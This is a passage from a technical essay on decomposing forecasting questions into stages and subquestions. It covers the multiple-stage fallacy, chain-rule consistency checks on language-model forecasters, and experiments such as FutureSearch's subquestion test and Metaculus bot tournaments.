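A small error also does less damage in a forecast than in the puzzle, where one wrong move ruins the solution. If a forecaster gives the application a 0.85 chance of acceptance instead of 0.9, the final forecast only falls from 0.36 to 0.34. Small errors matter when many of them push the forecast in the same direction.

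Many subquestions in a forecast have answers that someone can check now, such as whether the trial has reported, how many similar applications the FDA accepted, and whether the arithmetic is right. Voting and separate contexts make sense for these subquestions. Finding the faulty step in a forecast of a future event is much harder, because Reppert and colleagues' method needs examples with known answers. A developer could use past events instead, as long as the model doesn't already know how they turned out.

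Reppert and colleagues mention long-range forecasting as a reason to supervise the reasoning as well as the result. Someone who can't wait decades for the outcome may end up rewarding forecasts that merely look good. Being able to inspect the assumptions helps in that case, whether or not writing them out makes the forecast more accurate.

Isolated workers who each estimate one part of a forecast still need some context. The worker who estimates the chance of approval needs to know that the question assumes an accepted application and a decision on time, or the final forecast may count those stages twice. News that affects several stages, such as staff cuts at the FDA, should go to every worker. But the workers don't need the direct forecast or what the client hopes to hear, since either could sway them, as the wrong suggestions swayed Claude.

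## Multiplying the stages, and whether the product comes out too low

When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of a question's stages, small errors in them can build up into a large error in the product. Some critics believe the product is usually too low.

### How errors build up along a chain

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the errors add up as well. Suppose a chain has *n* stages, the error in the logarithm of each estimate has variance *s*², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error in the logarithm of the product then has variance

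*n* × *s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance is *ns*², so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of stages. If they are fully correlated (ρ = 1), the variance is *n*²*s*², so the typical error grows in proportion to the number of stages. The table shows the factor by which the product is typically wrong if each stage is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 (*s* = 0.2).

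| Stages | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 7.4 |

These are relative errors. In percentage points, the error can shrink as the product gets smaller, which is why multiplying the three stages of the drug question slightly reduced the random error. If six stages are each estimated at 50%, with independent errors of about ten points, the product is 1.6% and is typically off by 0.8 points. An error that size hardly affects the Brier score, even though it is half of the estimate.

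Random errors don't make the product too low on average, even if they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose two stages each have a probability of 0.5, and a forecaster is equally likely to judge both at 0.4 or both at 0.6. The product is either 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.26, slightly above the correct 0.25.

A consistent bias, by contrast, compounds across stages. If every stage has a probability of 0.9 but the forecaster puts it at 0.8, five stages give 0.33 instead of 0.59, and ten give 0.11 instead of 0.35. Few people would notice a ten-point error in a single stage, but over ten stages it cuts the final probability by more than two-thirds.

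### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the race for delegates and the endgame. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%.

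Trump won the nomination. In early January 2016, Silver was still giving him only a 12 or 13% chance, according to Morris (2016) in *Fortune*. In a post-mortem that May, Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% "would have been entirely appropriate" (quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky*, 2016).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, had already used the article as an example of what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*: listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a misleadingly small number. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

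That gap suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one, because the 25% should be an average over all the ways Trump could have got that far, including narrow escapes, while the market was pricing only the way it actually happened. Yudkowsky's explanation of the error matters more than the example. He says people don't take into account what passing the earlier stages would mean, avoid high probabilities, and forget other routes to the outcome.

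### Passing one stage changes the odds of the next

If the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with each color equally likely, the chance of drawing ten blue beans is one in three, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too. Multiplying one-third by itself ten times, as if each draw were independent, would wrongly put the chance at about one in 59,000.

Something similar could explain Silver's forecast. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a serious contender, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a fad, with a 40% chance at each. (These numbers are invented, and chosen to fit the story.) Seen from August 2015, every stage has a probability of

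0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5,

just as Silver said. But the chance of passing all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.11,

which is seven times Silver's product and within the range he later called appropriate. Each success makes it more likely that Trump is a serious contender, so the correct conditional probabilities for the six stages are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets said.

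The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the stages gives the right answer in both examples when the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier stages. Silver presumably knew that, but Yudkowsky argues that even people who know the rule don't adjust the later probabilities enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds much less than watching it happen would.

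Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that *cryonics* works, meaning that someone frozen after death is eventually revived. Kaufman had listed everything that would have to go right. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he points out that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He also gave a low probability that a simulation of his brain would be too expensive to run, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers.

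Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine such a world fully, and considers this a reason to take his own estimate less seriously. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example of the difficulty. By Kaufman's numbers, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to check about 30 estimates for effects like this.

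The same problem arises when two people disagree. Suppose an analyst thinks the FDA will probably reject a drug, while a colleague expects every stage to go smoothly. If the first few stages go smoothly, the analyst should trust the colleague more about the remaining ones, even without knowing why the colleague was right. In the Trump example, "Trump is a serious contender" could be replaced with "the people who take Trump seriously are right". This problem is easy to overlook, and it may be the most important cause of products that are too low, since people often estimate a chain of stages because somebody else thinks the outcome is likely.

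### Reluctance to give high probabilities

Yudkowsky also argues that people prefer middling probabilities. The markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages corresponds to about 90% for one and 80% for the other. Without a market to support them, those figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who know that people are often wrong when they say 90%. But anyone who refuses to give such high probabilities can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages.

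Whether this makes the product too low depends on the stages. Suppose a forecaster pulls every probability a quarter of the way towards 50%, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.2 becomes 0.275. The table compares the product of the stages with a direct forecast that has the same bias.

| Chain | Correct answer | Product of the stages | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stages at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
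| 10 stages at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 3 stages at 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.13 |

When the stages are likely, the same bias causes a much larger error in the product than in a direct forecast. When they are unlikely, the product is too high but still far more accurate than the direct forecast. This fits the experiments on quantities, in which breaking up the question helped most when the answer was extreme.

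It isn't clear that forecasters have this bias. Studies usually find that people are overconfident, and people also tend to overrate outcomes that somebody has spelled out for them. Earlier studies found that language models hedge towards 50%. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a standard correction that pushes forecasts away from 50% worsened the Brier score of an AI forecaster based on GPT-5.1 by 1.7%. Those were forecasts of whole questions, though, and a model may behave differently when it judges one stage of a chain.

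Kaufman accepts part of the criticism. His first cryonics estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later decided was too much. Yudkowsky suggests that skeptics are tempted to add more stages, but Kaufman denies that he was. He had decided in advance what probability would be enough for him to sign up, and says he would have been glad to reach it.

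Kaufman also gives an example in which he says multiplying stages is much more accurate than guessing the final number directly. Businesses estimate what share of people who see an advertisement will buy the product by multiplying the share who click, the share of those who open an account, and so on. But a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so the rates are already conditional and nobody has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. There were no such records for Trump's nomination, and the drug question has them for some of its stages.

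### Other routes to the outcome

The product of the stages is the probability that *all* of them happen. If the outcome can also happen without some of them, its probability is higher. One way to correct for this is to estimate how often the outcome, when it does happen, comes about through every listed stage:

P(outcome) = P(outcome and all stages) / P(all stages | outcome).

For example, if multiplying the stages gives 2%, and about a third of such outcomes happen without going through every stage, the corrected probability is 0.02 / (2/3) = 3%.

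Other routes to the outcome matter more when the product is small. A route that adds three percentage points hardly changes a forecast of 36%, but it more than doubles a forecast of 2%.

Yudkowsky doesn't think forgotten routes were critical to Silver's forecast, although the last stage did turn out to be optional because Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight at the convention. Kaufman left other routes out of his cryonics estimate on purpose. He considered physical revival as an alternative to scanning and simulating the brain, but put its chance of working below 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are toxic.

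If every stage is strictly required, as acceptance for review is, there is no probability from other routes to add to the product. Missing routes are a problem when a stage describes only one way past an obstacle, such as "the trial succeeds". It is usually better to reword such a stage ("the FDA finds the evidence sufficient") than to estimate all the exceptions.

### Listing many routes has the opposite effect

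Suppose ten independent threats could each bring down a government this year. Each has a probability of 10%, but a forecaster puts it at 20%. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65,

while the forecaster's numbers give 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. This is the ten-stage chain from earlier turned upside down. To survive, the government has to get past all ten threats, and the forecaster has put its chance of doing so at 0.11 instead of 0.35.

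In a chain, success at one stage usually makes success at the next more likely, so treating the stages as independent gives a product that is too low. Treating threats to a government as independent has the opposite effect and makes its chance of falling too high. Threats tend to come together, for example in a recession, so their successes are concentrated in fewer years, and at least one success in a given year is less likely. If all ten threats, each with a 10% chance, always succeeded or failed together, the government's chance of falling would be 10%, not 65%.

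Someone can therefore make an event look unlikely by listing the stages it must pass through, or likely by listing the ways it might happen. Few people write out a probability for each way. They are more likely to say only that there are many ways it could happen, which has much the same effect on readers but gives them no numbers to check.

When exactly one of a set of answers must be true, some AI models give the answers probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly. Jev's probabilities for three such answers added up to about 114%.

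### Do language models follow the chain rule?

If an AI forecaster answers the whole question and each stage separately, anyone can check whether the answers agree before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten such checks. One uses the chain rule to compare a model's forecast that three events will all happen with the product of its separate forecasts for them.

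The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles, and the model answered each one separately. The researchers counted a failure if the mismatch was at least as serious as assigning probabilities that add up to 110% to an event and its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the three-event check on 30% of the platform questions and 54% of the news questions. It failed the two-event version on 41% of the platform questions and 66% of the news questions. The scores don't show whether the products were too low or too high.

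Models that followed the chain rule more closely also forecast more accurately. The correlation between a model's inconsistency on the two-event chain-rule check and its Brier score was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Perhaps that check is too easy to pass. A model that answers 50% to everything passes it but fails the chain-rule check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The researchers tested only a few models, and some of the correlation reflects that better models do better at both tasks.

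Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured all the contradictions in a set of forecasts at once. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and it exists only if the probabilities contradict one another. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. This profit equals the size of the smallest correction that would remove every contradiction, where a correction's size is the largest change it makes to any one probability. The correction averaged 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for Mistral Small 3.2.

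The more coherent models were again more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some models' training data may have included the stock prices. The contradictions in GPT-OSS-120B's answers grew when the researchers added questions that combined two stocks or two days. They also grew about tenfold when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as a user's uninformed guess of 70%. Averaging five answers hardly helped, because all five were the same 95% of the time.

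### Separate questions and shared conversations

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same with ForecastBench questions. They tested three models on 30 small sets of related questions, checking the answers against rules such as that a film can't be more likely to score above 95% than above 90%. When asked each question in a separate conversation, the models contradicted themselves in more than half of the sets for almost every rule. When asked the questions in a shared conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of the sets, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30.

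This makes it harder to decide how an AI forecaster should answer its subquestions. Answering them in separate contexts protects the answers from anchoring, but the answers may contradict one another. A shared conversation makes the numbers agree, but a model that has already forecast 50% for the drug may simply adjust the stage probabilities until they multiply to 50%. Agreement between the product and the direct forecast would then be no evidence that either is right.

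Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether newer models agree with themselves when they can't see their other answers. In one problem, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how reliable two of them have been in the past. In separate calls, the model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The last three combine by the law of total probability, and since the problems are artificial, there is an exact right answer:

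0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own combined answers by less than two percentage points on average. For some of the other five, the mismatch persisted when the questions were reworded.

Answers combined from the parts were closer to the truth than direct answers on only 39 to 49% of the problems, depending on the model. Combining reduced the average error for three of the seven models, and only slightly.

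Some of the problems ask for the probability that several linked claims are all true, which is the closest these tests come to a chain of stages. One of the splits is a two-stage product, which multiplies the probability that a key claim is true by the probability of the rest if it is. On these problems, Claude Haiku 5.5's combined answers tended to be lower than its direct ones, as critics of multiplication would expect, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be higher.

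The size of the gap between a model's direct and combined answers was more useful than its direction. When the two answers were far apart, the direct answer had two to five times the error it had when they agreed. Which answer to trust in those cases depended on the model, since the combined answer was better 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Does making forecasts consistent make them accurate?

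Since consistent models tend to be accurate, it's tempting to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their program asked the model related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules that the program enforced, but not reliably on other rules, and they didn't become reliably more accurate. (The chain rule was not among the enforced rules.)

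Yuan and colleagues ran a more thorough test with GPT-5.1 and web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. For each one, another model wrote related questions, such as ones about the opposite event, alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 answered them separately, and its answers were badly inconsistent. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by about 22 points (a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight). For longer lists of mutually exclusive outcomes, the total was off by about 47 points.

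The researchers tried several ways of improving the forecasts. In some, a small model they had trained on past outcomes took GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for all the related questions and produced new probabilities. Negative numbers mean the Brier score improved.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Make the smallest changes that remove all contradictions | −2.8% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to remove the contradictions | +4.0% |
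| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Trained model | −9.3% |
| Trained model, not rewarded for consistency | −9.7% |
| Trained model, with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% |

The trained model removed more than 80% of the contradictions in the forecasts, but this consistency doesn't seem to be what made them accurate. The model was just as accurate without the reward for consistency, and about as accurate without the related questions. The small differences between those three rows could be due to chance. Its accuracy did fall without the reasoning behind the forecasts.

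A calculation from the same paper shows why removing contradictions has limited benefits. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts contradict each other, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the correct numbers are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the second forecast improves, but the first, which was right, gets worse.

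The smallest correction that removes the contradictions can't increase the forecasts' total squared distance from the correct probabilities, because the correct probabilities never contradict one another. But it can make any single forecast worse, including the one the client asked about. It also uses only the numbers, so it doesn't account for whether a forecast is based on good evidence or a guess.

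### Checking a product before using it

If a direct forecast differs from the product of the stage probabilities, the forecaster can use the difference to look for the mistake. Suppose someone first gives the drug question a direct forecast of 0.4, then splits it into eight stages, gives each a probability of 0.8, and multiplies them to get 0.17. The product is less than half the direct forecast, so the forecaster needs to recheck the stages.

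The probabilities for the later stages are the most likely to be too low. Before estimating each one, the forecaster can describe the world in which the earlier stages have gone well, as if writing a news report from next November: the FDA accepted the application, its inspectors found no problems, and outside experts voted for the drug. The forecaster should then ask what probably explains this good news. Perhaps the drug is better than it looked. If the explanation also makes success at the remaining stages more likely, their probabilities should rise, often to 0.9 or more.

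Merging stages reduces the number of times a bias can enter. The forecaster who pulls every probability a quarter of the way towards 50% gets 0.11 from ten stages that should give 0.35. If they merge the stages into two blocks of five and judge each block as a whole, the product is 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32. The best stages to merge are those that depend on the same thing, such as the quality of the company's data, and those that almost never fail on their own. A stage is worth keeping separate if it has its own track record or if somebody is going to research it individually.

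Finally, the forecaster can assume that the FDA approved the drug even though one of the stages failed, and try to explain how. If a plausible story comes to mind quickly, the chain is missing a route, or one of its stages is too narrow. Similarly, if a forecast adds up many routes, the forecaster can assume that none of them happened and look for a common reason.

If the two numbers are still far apart, Potash's results suggest tracking which method has been more accurate for that model on past questions and giving that method more weight.

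## Giving subquestion forecasts to an AI forecaster as evidence

An AI forecaster can read the answers to its subquestions and then make one overall judgment, rather than multiplying them or using another formula. For the drug question, separate copies of a model might estimate a 40% chance that the last trial succeeds and a 50% chance that the company hires sales staff. The final forecaster reads these estimates and the research behind them, then gives a probability of approval.

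Giving an AI forecaster the subquestion forecasts as evidence avoids some of the problems with multiplying them. The subquestions don't have to cover every stage, and they can overlap or be about indicators. The final forecaster can ignore an estimate that looks wrong, whereas every error affects a product. But nobody can check how much weight each answer got, as they could with an explicit formula. The forecaster may also count the same news twice if several answers rely on it.

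### The FutureSearch experiment

Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, tested this method on 500 questions picked at random from their set of 1,499. It had four steps:

1. On 21 October 2025, GPT-5 searched the web and summarized what it found about the main question.
2. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions.
3. On 23 October, GPT-5 researched each subquestion and gave it a probability, without being told the main question.
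4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read all the research and the subquestion forecasts, then gave the final probability. Its prompt said to use the subquestion forecasts if they were helpful, but not to anchor on them too much.

For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also made direct forecasts using only the research from the first step. It couldn't search the web in either case. (Google had not yet released the model in October, so the researchers gave it the stored research later and told it that the date was still the day of the research.)

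The agent's instructions specified that the subquestions should be informative, but not that they should be about causes or that their answers should settle the main question. By contrast, Reber and colleagues ask in one of their prompts for components that "taken together, determine the answer". The FutureSearch experiment therefore tests informative subquestions in general, not causal ones.

The subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, or about 6%. To see how much of this could be luck, the researchers used a *bootstrap*. They drew 10,000 random samples of 500 questions from the original 500, allowing repeats, and compared the two methods on each sample. The forecasts with subquestions were more accurate in 94.4% of the samples.

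The paper's abstract calls the improvement "significant", but at 94.4% it narrowly misses the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance. If the 94.4% comes from a one-sided test, the improvement is about 1.6 standard errors and the two-sided p-value is about 0.11.

### Better calibration, slightly worse refinement

| Gemini 3 Pro on the 500 questions | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement (higher is better) |
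|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecast | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| With subquestions | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

Gemini 3 Pro's improvement came entirely from calibration. Its refinement, or how well it could tell which events would happen, fell a little, perhaps by chance. If the subquestions had uncovered useful facts, refinement should have risen.

A developer could improve calibration more simply, without subquestions, by correcting a model's bias towards Yes. On the full set of questions, the average forecasts of the models that Bosse and colleagues tested ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Lowering every forecast by eight points could improve the Brier score of a model that averages 37% by about 0.006 (the square of the bias), which is two-thirds of the gain from the subquestions. The developer would need past questions to estimate the bias.

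Outcomes in the sample may also have happened to go against the direct forecasts, which would tend to make another method look better by comparison than it really is. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro's direct forecasts had a Brier score of 0.134 and a calibration error of 0.013, half their calibration error on these 500 questions.

### Was it the subquestions or the extra work?

The forecasts with subquestions also used several more rounds of research, done two days later. Two days can matter when all the questions resolve by the end of December. If a forecaster's Brier score fell steadily from 0.141 to zero over the remaining 71 days, it would fall by 0.004 in two days, almost half of the improvement.

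But later news and extra research should mainly have raised refinement, and refinement fell. Perhaps reading more material of any kind made Gemini 3 Pro more cautious. We can't tell from this experiment, because it didn't include a version with the same amount of extra research but without subquestions.

The test by Yuan and colleagues is the closest to that version. Their trained model did about as well with ten forecasts of the same question as with forecasts of related questions (p = 0.78 for the difference). Using related questions took slightly less compute, because each group contained about seven questions on average, including the original.

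They also tried a method more like FutureSearch's, with no special training. GPT-5.1 read its own forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of related questions, then gave a new probability. This improved the Brier score by 5.8% compared with a single forecast, slightly less than the 6.6% from averaging ten forecasts of the original question.

FutureSearch's 6% gain is about the same size, although it comes from different models and questions. Yuan and colleagues' related questions were also less informative than FutureSearch's, because they were only logical variants of the original question. A good subquestion about the drug's trial could lead the forecaster to something new, while "Will the FDA *fail* to approve the drug?" probably won't. Even so, a developer who can run several extra forecasts per question should first check how much repeating the main question would help.

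If the developer does use subquestions, they should probably give the final forecaster the research as well as the probabilities, because Yuan and colleagues' trained model lost most of its advantage without the reasoning behind the forecasts.

### Telling a model to break up the question

An approach that takes less compute is to prompt the model to break down the question and forecast in a single answer. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Each prompt was given to four models without web search (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B).

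Three of the prompts asked for some kind of decomposition. The table compares them with a few others. Negative numbers mean the prompt improved the Brier score.

| Prompt | Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in Yes | −0.014 |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Time decomposition | Estimate the probability for each period, then combine | −0.008 |
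| Event decomposition | Estimate the probability of each key event or factor, then combine | +0.007 |
| Fermi estimate | Estimate the main components, then combine | +0.008 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it on each piece of information | +0.030 |

Of these, only the harm from the Bayesian prompt was statistically significant in the main analysis. A simpler analysis also found significant gains from three prompts, including frequency-based reasoning, but none of them asked for decomposition. The standard error for event decomposition was about 0.006, so the results are compatible with anything from a gain of 0.004 to a loss of 0.018. A gain as large as FutureSearch's 0.009 looks unlikely for this prompt and these models.

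The event decomposition prompt didn't lower the average forecast, although its instruction to consider "how probabilities compound" might have been expected to. The average was 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the control prompt. The forecasts were more confident, an average of 16.7 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. Chain of thought raised confidence slightly more and still had a better Brier score than the control, so confidence alone doesn't explain why event decomposition did no better.

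In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested longer prompts. One prompt, written by superforecasters, resembles a search for cruxes. The model gives its odds for the event, thinks of two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, gives new odds for each case, and then gives a final answer.

This prompt was the only one in the second study with a significant effect, and it made forecasts worse by 0.023. In the simpler analysis, forecasts were worse by 0.016, which was not significant after correcting for the number of prompts.

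The prompt may have failed because it covers only what follows if each statement is true. In the invented drug example, the forecast is 60% if the trial succeeds and 56% if the company hires sales staff. The prompt leaves out how likely each event is and what the forecasts would be if they didn't happen (20% and 16%, respectively). A model that averaged 60% and 56% with its original 36% would answer 51%. The test results fit this explanation, since forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while each model's average across all the prompts was between about 41% and 45%.

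FutureSearch's method avoids this mistake by estimating the probability of each subquestion. It also gives the model new material to read. The models in the prompt experiments could use only what they already knew, and their average Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.23 were not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. We can therefore infer little from those experiments about current AI forecasters that can search.

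### Subquestions that guide the search

A subquestion can also help even if the forecaster doesn't assign it a probability. For example, "How long did the FDA take to review similar applications?" is useful because it gives the forecaster something to look up.

Early AI forecasters worked somewhat like this. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which a model turned each question into several search queries and rated the relevance of the articles before making a forecast. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of search made forecasts much more accurate than no search. That comparison doesn't show whether several narrow queries are better than one search for the main question.

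Newer systems divide the research among several agents. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes one in which a planner gives each agent a different angle and another step combines their work. For a question about the S&P 500 stock index in the first quarter of 2026, one agent followed the market's current path, another studied how the index had moved in past first quarters, and a third looked for economic news and events that could disrupt the market late in the quarter. Because the agents gather different kinds of evidence about the same outcome, the system has no probabilities of successive stages to multiply.

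### What the bot tournaments add

Metaculus's tournaments show that the software around a model matters, but not which parts. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with more elaborate software beat plain bots by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month from better models, so good software helped roughly as much as nine months of model improvement.

A survey of 39 bot makers after that tournament found that the prizewinners made about 28 calls to language models per question, compared with 7 for the others, and tended to use more sources. Most of the winners also averaged several forecasts. The survey did not link subquestions to better scores, but this is only weak evidence against them, because bot makers who wrote subquestions may have counted them as part of their research.

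Lee and colleagues report that one earlier winner, the best bot in the last quarter of 2024, did ask about alternatives to the main question. For example, if the question was whether the economy would first shrink in the fall, the bot also asked about the summer and the winter. This probably helped keep its probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. But the bot had many features, and we can't tell from a single win how much any one of them contributed.

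Metaculus also had a program search for better prompts. Starting from the standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots, the program wrote 25 alternatives, tested them on 112 questions, combined and altered the best five, and repeated this until it had tried 100 prompts. The researchers then tested the best prompts on 230 other questions. Because these questions were still open, the researchers scored the forecasts by how well they matched the average human forecast on the site. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and matching the human average exactly scores 38.8.

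The best new prompt raised GPT-4.1's score from 15.0 to 21.5. The search did not improve the score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which was 18.1 with the best new prompt and 20.3 with the standard one. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on "red/blue teaming", in which opposing sides argue over the forecast.

Even that gain disappeared when Metaculus entered the improved GPT-4.1 prompt in the fall 2025 tournament. It averaged 2.8 points per question over about 350 questions, compared with 4.7 for the standard prompt. Forecasts can match the human average and still be wrong, and a method's advantage on one set of questions can easily fail to carry over to the next.

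*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that gains developers credit to the language model may come from the search, the prompt or the averaging. It recommends removing one component at a time and measuring the difference. Gains credited to subquestions may also come from other components, and the same test can check this.

### How many questions a fair test needs

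Bosse and colleagues don't calculate how many questions would confirm their result, but their bootstrap gives a rough answer. If a gain of 0.009 on 500 questions is about 1.59 standard errors, the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of about 0.127 on a single question. (Schoenegger and colleagues measured almost the same figure, 0.128, when they compared event decomposition with their control prompt.)

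A common standard is that a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. The true gain then has to be about 2.80 standard errors, of which 1.96 are for reaching significance and 0.84 are for doing so 80% of the time. The number of questions needed is therefore

500 × (2.80 / 1.59)² ≈ 1,550.

This estimate assumes that the true gain is 0.009. First results often overstate an effect. If the true gain is half as large, the test needs four times as many questions, or about 6,200.

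Samples of this size exist. FutureSearch's full set has almost enough questions for the first calculation, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. But past questions are only useful if the answers aren't in the model's training data and its search results contain no news from after the forecast date. Similar questions also provide less evidence than independent ones, and some of Yuan and colleagues' 1,587 test questions differ only in their deadlines.

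Showing that subquestions beat a good alternative takes even more questions. Yuan and colleagues' trained model did better than averaging ten forecasts, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). By the same calculation, confirming a difference of that size would take almost 8,000 questions.

Researchers need fewer questions if they reduce the noise in the scores. They could run each method several times per question and average the scores, which removes some of the model's randomness. They could also compare forecasts with market prices instead of outcomes, which removes the luck in how each event turned out. But a forecaster who is more accurate than the market will then score worse than one who copies it.

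### What to compare

A larger sample would not fix the missing comparisons. A fair test would give the same final model the same questions in at least six versions, with all research done on the same day:

| Version | What the final forecast is based on | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The original research | The starting point |
| Corrected | The direct forecast, adjusted for bias measured on earlier questions | Whether subquestions only fix calibration |
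| Repeated | An average of several direct forecasts, at the same total cost as the full version | Whether averaging does as well |
| More research | The original research plus further searches on the main question, at the same total cost | Whether any extra research would do |
| Subquestion research | The original research plus research on the subquestions, without their probabilities | Whether subquestions help by guiding the search |
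| Full | The original research plus research and probabilities for the subquestions | Whether forecasting the subquestions adds anything |

The "corrected" version matters most for explaining FutureSearch's result, because all of the gain was in calibration. The researchers could run it on their existing forecasts without new research. They should also apply the same correction to the full version, because subquestions might still help a forecaster after its bias is removed.

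To find out whether *causal* subquestions are better than others, the researchers would have to run the full version twice, once with subquestions about causes and once with subquestions about indicators. The two sets should be about equally uncertain and equally easy to research. Otherwise the causal subquestions could do worse just because they are harder to look up. For the drug question, the researchers might compare "Will the last trial succeed?" with "Will the company hire sales staff?", whose answers would be almost equally useful to a forecaster.

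## Combining causes through odds and causal graphs

In the FutureSearch experiment, a model read the subquestion forecasts and chose how much weight to give each one. In other AI forecasters, a model estimates how strongly each cause or piece of evidence bears on the question, and a program combines these estimates with a fixed formula. Anyone can then see how much each estimate changed the forecast, or remove one and recalculate.

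### Multiplying odds

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The drug's 0.36 corresponds to odds of 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625. An *odds multiplier*, also called a likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a piece of evidence changes the odds:

multiplier = P(evidence | event) / P(evidence | no event).

In the 100 invented drug applications from the first section, 24 of the 36 approved drugs had successful trials, and so did 16 of the other 64. The multiplier for a successful trial is therefore (24/36) / (16/64) = 2.67. It raises the odds from 0.5625 to 1.5, and converting those odds to a probability gives 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, the same answer as before.

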